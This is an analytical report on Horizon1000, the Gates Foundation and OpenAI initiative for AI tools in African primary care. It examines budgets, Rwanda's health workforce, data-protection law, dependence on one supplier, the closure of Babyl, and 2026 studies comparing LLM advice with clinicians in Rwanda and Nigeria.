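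Software can halve a visit only if it takes over work that now fills at least half of it. Suppose a clinical officer spends 4 minutes of a 13-minute consultation typing. Perfect transcription would cut the visit to 9 minutes. If the system also gave advice that took as long to deal with as AI Consult's, the visit would go back up to 12.4 minutes. A clinic with heavy paperwork could save more, but examining a patient and explaining a treatment will still take time.

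"Efficient" can also describe the whole clinic. A patient who knows that the HIV nurse works on Tuesdays doesn't make a wasted journey on Monday, and an appointment system can shorten the queue even if each consultation takes as long as before. These gains seem more likely than a doubling of the speed of visits, but they depend on electronic records and up-to-date clinic timetables. Gates noted that paper records are an unreliable way to identify patients and take up clinicians' time.

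### What the partners did not disclose

Neither statement gives the split between cash and technology. If OpenAI contributes credits for its models, the value of those credits depends on the price it sets, and a clinic can't use them to buy a tablet or pay a trainer. It is also unclear which part of OpenAI is paying, since its statement names only OpenAI. According to Jerving, Gates said that a foundation owns about a quarter of the company and that Horizon1000 is OpenAI's first purely philanthropic initiative.

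The partners did not name a product either. They could adapt ChatGPT, fund local companies to build on OpenAI's models, or put a tool like AI Consult into each country's EMR. These options would need different equipment and carry different risks. Since the partners left the choice of uses to African governments, they may not have decided on a product by January.

Two earlier awards may indicate the direction. In November 2025 the foundation committed $2,213,251 over three years to a company in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, according to the Gates Foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025). The grant is for using AI in Rwandan primary care to improve health workers' decisions, efficiency and patients' access, and to produce evidence that other countries can use. These aims are very close to those of Horizon1000. The same month the foundation committed $4,303,227 over three years to an American non-profit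 that supports Rwanda's health ministry with data analysis and AI for primary care, according to the Gates Foundation's *Clinton Health Access Initiative Inc* (2025). Neither entry mentions Horizon1000, so the awards may be part of the $50 million, preparation for it or separate work.

OpenAI wrote that it would learn openly and measure success by what improves care for patients and health workers. This is a better standard than counting installations, but OpenAI named no outcome to measure, no clinics for comparison and no date for publishing results. The Gates Foundation knew how little evidence existed. In February 2026 it announced a separate programme, EVAH, to fund evaluations of AI health tools. Of 86 randomised trials of such tools between 2018 and 2023, only four took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led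 Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). Because Horizon1000 will equip its 1,000 clinics in stages, it could compare clinics that receive the tools early with those that receive them later, but only if someone plans the comparison before the rollout begins.

The partners promised that the tools would follow national clinical guidelines and be optimised for accuracy, privacy and security, GeekWire reported. They did not publish terms for patients' data, such as who stores the records, in which country, and whether OpenAI may train models on them. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in Davos that AI models for her country need training on its own data. Such training could improve the models' advice, but it makes the missing terms more important.

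### Rwanda's shortage of health workers

Gates said the partnership chose to start in Rwanda because of its shortage of health workers. He wrote that the country has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the WHO recommends about four, and that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace. AP reported the figure as one worker per 1,000 "patients", which is probably a mistake, because such ratios normally compare staff with the whole population.

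Rwanda has about 14 million people, so one health worker per 1,000 people means about 14,000 workers, and four per 1,000 would mean 56,000. Closing that gap of 42,000 over 180 years would mean adding roughly 230 workers a year, before allowing for population growth. But the government's 4×4 reform aims to quadruple the health workforce in four years, which would take more than 10,000 additional workers a year.

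Cullinan reported from Davos that Rwanda had set itself this goal two years earlier and had almost achieved it. This is hard to reconcile with Gates's figures, because a country that had nearly quadrupled its staff from one per 1,000 would be close to the recommended level and would not need 180 years to reach it. Cullinan gave no numbers, and the progress may be in students recruited for training who are not yet working. The 180-year figure looks like a projection from the slow growth before the reform. Rwanda has a real shortage on either account, but 180 years is a poor forecast for a country that is rapidly expanding its training.

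The ratio also leaves out most of the people who give basic care in Rwanda. The country has 58,000 community health workers, according to a July 2026 report in Kigali's *New Times*, republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Ingabire put the number at over 60,000. Either figure is about four per 1,000 people, so Gates's figure of one per 1,000 cannot include them.

According to the July report, these workers are in teams of four, and each team serves about 60 households. That would cover only 870,000 households, roughly a quarter of the country. If each worker served 60 households, they would cover about 3.5 million, which fits the population much better. Each worker would then look after perhaps 240 people.

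Ingabire wanted Horizon1000 to provide decision support for these workers and take over some of their administrative tasks. About 70% of the cases they handle each year are malaria, she said, and the government wants AI to improve diagnosis and to predict when and where cases will occur. Predicting an outbreak requires statistical models of past cases, weather and mosquito breeding, and a chatbot would add little. For diagnosis, a rapid blood test can already detect malaria in a village. A language model might help more when the test is negative and the worker has to decide whether a feverish child needs antibiotics, a clinic or only rest.

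The partners set their target as a number of clinics, while the minister spoke mainly about people who work outside them. The phrase "surrounding communities" covers both. But a tool for a clinical officer at a computer is not much use to a volunteer visiting homes with a phone, so Rwanda may need at least two products.

### Rwanda's AI institutions

Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* credits the choice of Rwanda to its record in digital health, its well-coordinated health system and its readiness to move from experiments to everyday use. Adegoke also mentioned the drones that deliver blood and medicines in Rwanda. Ingabire said that about 97% of the population had internet access, a high figure for a mostly rural country. Need alone doesn't explain the choice, since many African countries are short of health workers.

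The Gates Foundation was already working with Rwanda's government on AI. On 4 April 2025, during an AI summit in Kigali, the two signed an agreement to set up the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub (Sugira, 2025, *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*). The foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years, according to allAfrica. The hub covers AI in general and aims to take applications that work on a small scale and spread them across the country. Ingabire told the Davos audience that many countries had struggled to get beyond pilots, and that Rwanda would pick a handful of uses it could deploy widely.

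The government also opened a National Health Intelligence Centre in Kigali in April 2025. According to allAfrica, it collects up-to-date information from community health workers, health centres and hospitals, and supports the agencies that run disease programmes and buy medical supplies. An AI lab at the centre works on predictions and on tools for medical decisions. The health ministry credits the centre with shorter waiting times, quicker ambulance dispatch and better disease surveillance, but the report gives no figures for these improvements. The lab was probably still at an early stage when Horizon1000 launched, because the foundation's November 2025 award to the Clinton Health Access Initiative was partly meant to make it operational.

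Such a central body could help with problems that advice in the consulting room can't solve. Ingabire said the government wanted AI to forecast demand for medicines so that clinics would not run out. Cullinan reported that, as well as working with OpenAI, the government was talking to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about a platform for national health planning.

These advantages make Rwanda a sensible but unusually favourable place to start. Sands praised its connectivity and its government's ability to carry out health plans, but warned that many primary care facilities in Africa lack internet access and some lack electricity. Success in 50 Rwandan clinics would show that the tools can work where the state has prepared for them, but it would be weaker evidence that they can work in a rural Nigerian clinic without reliable power.

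### What $50 million could pay for

Divided equally, $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, or about $16,700 a year over three years. Running the language model would take only a small part of that. If each clinic has 40 visits a day on 300 days a year, and the model costs 4 cents a visit, a figure from the later Nairobi trial, then the yearly cost is

$$1{,}000 \text{ clinics} \times 40 \text{ visits} \times 300 \text{ days} \times 0.04 \text{ dollars} = 480{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

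The number of visits is an assumption, since the partners have not said which clinics they will choose. Penda's clinics, which are open day and night, each receive about 70 visits a day. The cost per visit could also be higher, because 4 cents pays only for advice to a clinician, and Gates also wants transcription and conversations with patients. The table shows what happens if these assumptions change, with all 1,000 clinics using the tools for three full years.

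| Assumption | Cost per year | Cost over three years | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 visits a day, 300 days a year, 4 cents a visit | $480,000 | $1.4 million | 3% |
| 70 visits a day, 365 days a year, 4 cents a visit | $1.0 million | $3.1 million | 6% |
| 40 visits a day, 300 days a year, 40 cents a visit | $4.8 million | $14.4 million | 29% |

In practice clinics would join gradually, so the totals would be lower. The model would become a major expense only if the cost per visit rose tenfold. Free advice at home could raise costs that much, because its cost grows with the number of users, not the number of clinics. If every Rwandan had ten conversations a year at 4 cents each, the annual cost would be $5.6 million in Rwanda alone.

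In the first case, about $48,500 per clinic is left for everything else. Clinics that keep paper records need computers or tablets, an EMR and an internet connection. Some also need a power supply. Staff need training and, if Penda's experience is a guide, coaching and feedback afterwards. Someone also has to adapt the tools to national guidelines and local languages.

Some of this work is done once per country rather than once per clinic. The two awards for Rwanda in November 2025, which total $6.5 million, give a rough idea of its cost. If Horizon1000 spent that much on national systems in each of the four countries that Gates named, it would use $26 million, and the amount left for each clinic would fall to about $22,500. That might be enough for a clinic that already has electronic records and reliable power. It seems low for a clinic that has neither, particularly if the money must also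 cover repairs and support until 2028.

The undisclosed split between cash and credits could change these sums more than any other detail. If half of the $50 million were credits for OpenAI's models, the credits would last 52 years at $480,000 a year, while the clinics would have only $25 million for equipment, training and everything else. That split would make sense only if patients used the models far more than clinicians did. If OpenAI's share is mostly money and engineers' time, the budget would cover much more.

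The $50 million budget equals about 0.4% of the $13 billion drop in health aid in 2025. The Global Fund alone has put about $170 million into AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years, according to Sands.

Gates argued that AI could make the remaining money go further, and he told Reuters that with innovation and AI "we can get back on track". By September his foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, was more guarded, saying that efficiency gains from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Suzman's view is more convincing, because even if the tools doubled what a clinic's staff could do, and so were worth far more than they cost, the clinic would still need money for the vaccines, medicines and salaries that aid used to cover.

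## Arguments over data, dependence and priorities after the launch

The main critics of Horizon1000 accepted that AI could help African clinics, but they objected that the partners had disclosed so little about patients' records and about costs after 2028. Some also doubted that software was the best use of scarce money. Several of the sharpest remarks were about other AI deals or health aid in general, so they apply to Horizon1000 only by analogy.

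### The case for moving early

Gates argues that waiting would itself be unjust. Speaking at a Rwandan medical university on 22 July 2026, he said that if things took their normal course, AI would go where customers can pay and benefit "a very narrow part of the world", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He wants African clinics to have it early because their staff are the most overloaded anywhere. Andrew Muhire of Rwanda's health ministry called Horizon1000 a "transformative opportunity", iAfrica reported. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, warned that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care.

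Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, who chairs the Africa HealthTech Summit in Kigali, thinks Africa is adopting AI too slowly. After Covid-19, he said in allAfrica's *Nsengimana* (2026), telemedicine use grew about 40-fold in some rich markets but only threefold in Africa. He also wants Africans to build AI and not only consume it, which counts against Horizon1000, though he was not discussing the partnership.

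Gates has also written about the dangers, saying that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer" or the "worst source of injustice". But *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports that his foundation puts less into safeguards than into spreading the benefits. The case against delay is persuasive for a tool that works, but it is a poor reason to leave the terms vague, since a government can decide where its patients' records go in far less time than poor countries have usually waited for new medicine.

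The partners also defend the programme by saying that African governments lead it. OpenAI promised its support to African leaders, and Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said her government would choose what to use the tools for. The Kenyan journalist George Kamau doubts that this amounts to control. "Technology providers set parameters. Donors define priorities," he wrote in TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems*, adding that local institutions adapt around them. Both accounts are partly right, because Rwanda can choose what the tools do, but OpenAI was already the technology partner when the programme was announced.

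### Who controls patients' records

The most detailed criticism comes from ICTworks, a website about technology in development work, which asks where the model will run. OpenAI's ordinary ChatGPT service sends text to computers in the United States by default, though business customers can pay to have it processed in a region they choose. A community health worker in Rwanda's Kayonza district might therefore be sending a patient's symptoms to Virginia.

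With a tool like AI Consult, the clinic keeps the record and sends the model a copy. Control over the data then depends on how long the company may keep that copy and whether it may train new models on it. The launch statements cover neither point. Removing names, as Penda did, makes patients harder to identify, but in a small village an age, a diagnosis and a date may be enough.

Rwanda has had a data protection law since 2021. The law distinguishes a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Horizon1000 the controller would probably be the health ministry or the clinic, and OpenAI would be a processor. The main rules, as the Rwanda Government Gazette (2021) prints them, are these:

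| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 42 | The controller tells people who will receive their data, and about any automated decisions or transfers abroad |
| 43 | The controller reports a data breach to the supervisory authority within 48 hours |
| 46 | Processing needs a legal ground, such as consent, a duty in the public interest or the work of a public body |
| 48 | Transfer abroad needs a ground such as authorisation, consent or public interest |
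| 49 | The controller signs a written contract with any foreign recipient |
| 50 | Data stay in Rwanda unless the authority has issued a certificate for storage abroad |

The New Times reported that the law also has special provisions for sensitive data such as health records. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, according to allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors*. If OpenAI is a processor, it would legally need the controller's agreement to train models on Rwandan records for its own purposes.

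The rules on transfers are harder to interpret. Article 48 seems to list alternative grounds for a transfer, but according to the allAfrica article, every transfer needs authorisation from the National Cyber Security Authority. Under Article 49, the authorisation ground does not apply to public bodies carrying out their functions, which could mean that a public clinic needs no authorisation or that it cannot rely on one. The public-interest ground remains under either reading, so the ministry could probably send records to a foreign model without asking each patient. It would still need a written contract, and the authority could suspend the transfer.

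The law restricts storage abroad more tightly. The consultancy PwC's *Why Data Protection in Rwanda Goes Beyond Registration* calls the storage certificate the rule that organisations "pretend does not exist". PwC sells advice on compliance, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the remark suggests that a strict law may not protect patients much in practice. Under the law, a company that operates without registration risks a fine of 1% of its worldwide turnover, and a person who unlawfully transfers data can go to prison for one to three years.

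Rwanda's government therefore has the legal power to set strict terms for OpenAI, but whether it has done so is unknown. ICTworks, writing after March 2026, found that the public documents still did not specify where the model would run.

Kamau is mainly concerned about the countries that come after Rwanda, where regulation may be weaker. African institutions have pushed back in recent disputes, although these were over health agreements with the US government, not Horizon1000. An early draft of a $1.6 billion deal would have given American agencies access to Kenya's national health database under US law, according to ICTworks. A consumer group sued, the High Court suspended the data-sharing parts, and the two governments changed the text so that Kenyan law prevails. An appeal court then temporarily lifted the suspension, with a final ruling due on 30 October 2026. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia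 rejected similar terms.

Nsengimana sees a drawback to such caution, complaining that African countries put walls around their data "in the name of sovereignty" and leave companies with dozens of small markets. Ingabire wants AI models trained on Rwandan data. Neither aim requires giving an American company unrestricted use of patients' records. A contract could allow training for Rwanda's benefit and forbid any other use.

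### Dependence on one supplier

ICTworks also asks who will pay in 2029. If the tools prove useful, staff will use them more and the bill will grow, but nobody commits to paying it in the launch documents. Kamau writes that after donors left earlier digital health programmes, software licences expired, equipment failed, and ministries inherited costs they had not planned for. "Longevity will matter more than launch," he wrote. He names no programme, but Babyl in Rwanda is an example.

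The language model would be one of the smaller costs of a tool for clinicians, and a health ministry could probably afford it even if OpenAI doubled the price. Losing donor money for equipment and coaching therefore looks like a greater danger than higher prices from OpenAI. An app that advises patients at home would be more vulnerable to price increases.

A newer model may respond differently to the local instructions that Penda wrote for GPT-4o, so someone has to test it before clinicians rely on it. A ministry without the staff for such tests would have to trust the supplier.

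The form of local adaptation also affects how easily a country can change suppliers. ICTworks points out that under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer does not automatically keep a model trained on the customer's data. If Rwanda paid for such training and later left OpenAI, it might lose the improved model. A ministry could take written instructions like Penda's to another company, because they are ordinary text.

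Supporters can answer that OpenAI is not the only supplier. The Gates Foundation also has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*, and Rwanda was holding its own talks with Anthropic in January. This gives the government some bargaining power. But a clinic benefits from competition only if its software can switch between models. Anthropic also contributes partly in usage credits, which tie that part of the aid to its models.

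ICTworks would prefer small models that run on cheap phones, and a group of about twenty governments buying AI services together. Such a group could demand common terms on data storage, audits and leaving a contract, and threaten to choose the French company Mistral or the Chinese company DeepSeek instead. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, speaking about AI deals in general, said that coordination between African governments is costly and that each has an incentive to negotiate alone. Her objection seems right for a programme due to finish by 2028. Rwanda could still write an exit clause into its own agreement.

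### Babyl's closure in 2023

Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, launched in 2016 according to the business school INSEAD, or in 2018 according to a newspaper report. Telecare Aware, a news site on remote care, reported that Babyl had a ten-year agreement with the government and $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation. Patients contacted Babyl by mobile phone, software sorted them by urgency, and a nurse or doctor advised them remotely. Patients then collected medicines or had tests at a local facility.

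*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, a 2026 study by Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, reports that the service reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities. By August 2020 the service had enrolled 2 million people, and about half of them had used it to seek care. Later counts range from 2.4 to 2.8 million users.

Babyl also seems to have provided good care. ICTworks describes a study that used standardised patients, who are trained to present the same illness to different providers. In the study, Babyl's staff prescribed 15 to 40% fewer unnecessary drugs and gathered more information in consultations that were 30% shorter.

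None of this protected Babyl from its parent's losses. Babylon lost $221.4 million in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy for two of its American subsidiaries, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). A rescue deal collapsed on 7 August 2023. The same day, Rwanda's health minister met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, to draw up a contingency plan. Babyl employed more than 600 people in Rwanda and had handled over 3.5 million consultations. Two weeks later Byamukama said the service was running normally and that she was looking for investors, but it stopped in September.

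Furere and colleagues instead say that Babyl halted "for system redesign" after problems with its integration and financing. They interviewed 192 people around 12 health centres and found real problems. Staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred," one said. Every participant over 50 had needed an agent's help to register, yet five of the 12 centres had no agent.

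But the interviews ended in January 2023, eight months before the closure, so they cannot show what caused it. The timing suggests that the parent's collapse was the immediate cause. The weaknesses in the service may help explain why nobody rescued the Rwandan business, though that is harder to establish. One of the researchers also works for the Rwanda Social Security Board, which coordinates a public insurance scheme whose members used Babyl.

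How closely Horizon1000 resembles Babyl depends on the product. Babyl employed the clinicians, so when it closed, patients lost the people who treated them. If a tool like AI Consult stopped working, the clinical officer could carry on as before. An AI application that patients consult at home would be closer to Babyl, because they might have come to rely on it instead of visiting a clinic.

OpenAI is much larger than Babylon was, but it could still go bankrupt or drop a small programme because its priorities have changed. Rwanda's data law leaves the handling of records after a company closes to a separate regulation, so the Horizon1000 agreements would need to specify how clinics get their data back and how much notice they receive.

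### Salaries, medicines and electricity

Kamau also objects that Horizon1000 is based on the assumption that paperwork is what holds clinics back. In many places, he writes, power cuts, poor connections, missing supplies and staff transfers interrupt care just as often. Enoh Ebong of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, similarly said that technology in general can do only so much without roads and power. Her remark appears in Rinaldi's *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (2026), an article about the foundation's wider spending on AI. Rinaldi asks whether digital tools can support a health system while its clinics are closing.

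Babyl's experience supports this. A health worker told Furere and colleagues that medicines were sometimes out of stock when patients came to collect them. Among rural participants, 78% reported poor or intermittent connections, compared with 24% in towns. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of experiences, so these percentages do not describe Rwanda as a whole. Ingabire's figure of 97% internet access may still be correct, because a village can have a signal that is too weak for a consultation.

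Salaries are the most obvious alternative use of the money, given that 943,000 trained health workers in the WHO's African region had no job in 2024. Suppose that employing a nurse costs $5,000 a year, an assumption that will be too low for South Africa and too high for some other countries. Over three years the money would pay for

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars}}{3 \text{ years} \times 5{,}000 \text{ dollars a year}} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ nurses}$$

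Spending the $50 million on nurses instead would add about three to each of the 1,000 clinics, which many patients would notice. But those nurses would be only about one in 280 of the region's unemployed health workers, which supports Gates's claim that hiring on this scale cannot close the staffing gap. The Penda study does not show whether software or extra staff would help more, because it had no group with extra staff. The money for nurses' salaries would run out when the grant did, as would the software budget. Part of the $50 million is not cash, so it could not pay wages.

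Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Rinaldi that the foundation sees no need to choose between the two, with ordinary health and education funding as the base and AI as an addition. *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (Beaty, 2026) reported in February that the foundation would not change course in response to the aid cuts. The foundation's budget supports his position. It planned to give away $9 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so even if it paid the whole $50 million in one year, Horizon1000 would take less than 0.6% of its giving.

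The objection is stronger for a single clinic. A health centre with reliable power and electronic records could start using an AI tool quickly, but one without electricity needs that first. Jerving reported that Peter Sands of the Global Fund, who expects AI to deliver "more bang for the buck", also warned in Davos of people with "a whole lot of hammers looking for nails". Sands thought building the tools was easier than training people to use them and keeping those people from leaving for technology companies. If the partners let Horizon1000's money pay for power and connections where clinics lack them, they would settle much of this dispute but reach fewer clinics.

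### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI would earn little directly from the clinics, because running the model for them costs little. It would gain more from a better reputation, future users and experience of how its models perform in ordinary care.

Gates openly acknowledges that companies care about their reputations, and he sees this as useful. His foundation funds a group that ranks drug companies on their work in global health, and he told the Davos audience that it would probably do the same for AI companies. "Fortunately, people care how they get rated," he said. If a ranking pushed companies to compete on what they do for poor patients, their concern for their reputations would benefit those patients.

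Good results from African clinics could help OpenAI win users for its health products elsewhere. It launched ChatGPT Health in the same month as Horizon1000, GeekWire reported. By October it was offering a version of ChatGPT free to verified American clinicians, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Babylon had used Rwanda similarly. Mobasher Butt, one of its doctors, said at an INSEAD event that much of the company's story was "demonstrating to investors that our model can work everywhere".

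Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance made a similar criticism of Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda. According to ICTworks, he agreed that Rwandans would receive training and that public services might improve, but said that Anthropic had found "somebody to absorb the cost of adoption". The same could happen with Horizon1000 if donors and governments pay to train thousands of health workers on one company's product. The training would tie those workers less closely to OpenAI if it taught skills that carry over to other tools.

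OpenAI presents the programme as a way to close the gap between what AI can do and what people get from it. This aim is charitable and also makes business sense. Gates expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the company, to give much more. He co-founded Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge of the company.

Mixed motives need not harm patients, but they matter when evaluating whether the tools worked. OpenAI paid for the Penda study and helped write it. Horizon1000's results would be easier to trust if researchers whom neither partner could overrule chose the outcomes in advance and published them.

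## Studies in Rwanda and Nigeria comparing AI advice with clinicians, 2026

Three studies published between January and March 2026 tested AI advice for the kinds of health workers that Horizon1000 aims to support, though none tested Horizon1000 itself. In Rwanda, LLMs wrote better answers to community health workers' questions than local doctors and nurses did. In the Nigerian city of Kano, physicians who examined the same patients saw little improvement in health workers' plans after an LLM commented on them. In Nairobi, reviewers found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of an LLM's responses, and clinicians at least partly adopted more than half of that advice. The Gates Foundation funded the Rwandan study and helped fund the Nigerian one.

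### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. After a day of training in December 2024, the workers spent three weeks recording spoken descriptions of typical patients on their phones in Kinyarwanda. For each patient, they gave the symptoms and background, what they thought and did, and what they wanted to ask a clinician. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings as inaudible, incomplete or badly structured, which left 5,609 questions.

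Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered the questions as if they were running an advice line, and five LLMs answered the same questions. Six senior Rwandan doctors scored the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve their disagreements.

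On questions in English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini 4.53 and 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16, and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. Every LLM outscored the clinicians on every measure, and the general practitioners averaged about 3.7, 0.83 points below Gemini.

One question was about a 52-year-old woman who weighed 38 kilograms and had begun speaking loudly during a discussion commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The worker had taken her to a quiet place and asked what else to do. The clinician replied in a few lines that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini suggested breathing exercises, warned against asking about the genocide, raised the possibility of malnutrition and listed places that could help. Gemini's answer is clearly more useful, but the worker would have to find the urgent parts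 among more than a dozen pieces of advice while sitting with a distressed woman.

The clinicians trailed the AI most on omissions. General practitioners scored 3.38 for omissions but 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content. Rutunda and colleagues think the evaluators favoured long, structured answers. A later analysis of such scores, described below, found that Rwandan doctors preferred longer answers only slightly, so length probably explains only a small part of the gap. The clinicians also received a fixed fee per question and had no patient in front of them, so they may have written less than they would have told a colleague who phoned for help.

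The study did not test whether health workers would ask the right question, understand the reply, act on it and be able to get the medicine, and a better answer improves care only if all of these happen. Nurses had already removed more than a fifth of the questions, some of which lacked information that a clinician would need. In practice an adviser would have to notice such gaps and ask about them, but the models gave one answer to each question and could not follow up. The study also compared LLMs with doctors on an imaginary advice line and did not measure how well community health workers decide on their own, which is what a tool would have to improve in most villages.

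A second Rwandan study uses real consultations in the districts of Nyabihu and Musanze. According to its protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025), community health workers record their visits on a smartphone, and software transcribes the recordings and translates them into English. An LLM then proposes possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a referral decision. General practitioners read the transcripts and judge the health workers' decisions and the model's.

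The study would show whether an LLM can work from an ordinary conversation instead of a carefully prepared question. Because it leaves health workers' routine unchanged, it can't measure whether the LLM's advice changes what they do. Only the protocol is public so far, and PATH's *Large language models for health equity* lists no results.

### Performance in Kinyarwanda

The doctors scored 105 of the 506 remaining questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The loss was small compared with Gemini's lead of 0.83, and the results partly address the concern that LLMs would fail health workers who don't use English.

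However, the models received unusually clean Kinyarwanda. Digital Umuganda's speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and linguists then corrected the text against the audio. The workers were also told to record in a quiet place and use standard terms. A health worker speaking to a live tool would have no linguist to correct a misheard age or drug name, so errors could be more common than the study suggests.

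Translation into English looks like a practical alternative. GPT-4o translated about half of the questions for the study, and linguists left roughly 96% of its translations unchanged, compared with 21% of those from Digital Umuganda's older translation tool. But translation adds a step and a delay, and the health worker still needs the answer in Kinyarwanda.

LLM answers also cost more in Kinyarwanda than in English. LLMs process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers charge by the token. Kinyarwanda words tend to break into more pieces because the models have learned from less text in the language. The average answer used 905 tokens in English and 1,173 in Kinyarwanda, which raised the cost from $0.0035 to $0.0044. Both amounts are far below the $3.80 per answer that the study paid nurses and the $5.43 it paid general practitioners, though Rutunda and colleagues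 say those fees probably exceed what clinicians would normally cost.

### The cost of checking the answers

Producing answers costs so little that checking them becomes the main expense. The senior doctors received $9.17 for each question and answer they scored. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question on each of 240 working days a year, they would ask 14.4 million questions a year.

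| Task | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM writes the answer in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 | $63,000 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus scores the answer | $0.122 | $1.8 million |
| A senior doctor scores the answer | $9.17 | $132 million |

Doctors could not check every answer, because a year of checking would cost more than twice Horizon1000's whole budget, and about $13 million even at a tenth of the fee. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), the source of the table's second row, tested whether LLMs could do the checking instead. The study had five LLMs score about 3,000 answers to Rwandan health workers' questions on the same 11 measures, and compared their scores with those of six doctors.

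An LLM judge counted as matching the doctors on a measure if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, matched them on only four of the 11 measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight measures, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A weighted average of three models, which the researchers call a jury, matched the doctors on five. Several judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, although Claude's scores were only slightly further from the doctors'.

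Agreement with the doctors is an awkward benchmark because the doctors often disagreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, agreement averaged 0.32 between pairs of doctors and 0.53 between pairs of LLMs, but was only 0.22 between an LLM and a doctor. The LLMs were therefore consistent with one another but applied a somewhat different standard from the doctors'.

Some of that difference is easy to correct. *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three LLMs on 300 hospital cases from a middle-income country. The jury gave lower scores than the expert panels but ranked the diagnoses in nearly the same order, and it agreed with the original panels better than a second panel of human experts did. When scores are too low but the ranking is correct, a statistical adjustment can align them with the experts'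 scores.

Adjustment cannot help when a judge gives every answer the same score, as nearly happened with demographic bias in the Rwandan study. The doctors thought some answers treated patients differently by traits such as sex, age or wealth, but the LLM judges gave almost every answer full marks. A health ministry that relied on the judges alone would not learn that a tool was giving worse advice about some groups.

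The LLM judges might do better with more specific instructions. Williams and colleagues used a short prompt and broad measures. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which an LLM did match physicians, the judge checks whether an answer contains particular facts. A ministry could have doctors write yes-or-no checks like these for the most dangerous situations, such as a baby who cannot feed, and use LLMs to apply them to every answer. It could also pay doctors to score a random 1% of answers. At the study's fee, that would cost about $1.3 million a year in Rwanda, which is expensive but possible.

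### Second opinions in Kano

The physicians who rated Penda's visits in 2025 saw only the written notes, so they could miss symptoms that the clinician had not asked about. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues avoided this problem by having a physician also examine every patient.

The study took place from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, with 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma, far more training than Rwanda's community health workers, and often provide most of the care in rural Nigerian clinics. Each worker questioned and examined a patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. The EMR sent the plan to an LLM, which returned comments, and the worker could then revise the plan.

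The patient next saw a physician, who started afresh and provided the treatment, so neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care. Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, including many whom the physician had not tested. The physician then rated the worker's two plans in random order without being told which one came after the LLM's comments. Since both plans came from the same worker and concerned the same patient, differences between workers or patients could not distort the comparison.

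The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians' ratings were much less favourable. The table covers 450 patients because a software error put the two plans in a fixed order during the first weeks.

| Problem the physician found | Plans before the LLM's comments | Change afterwards (points) | Clear effect? |
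|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 | No |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 | No |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 | No |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 | Yes |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 | No |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 | Yes |
| Risk of short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 | No |
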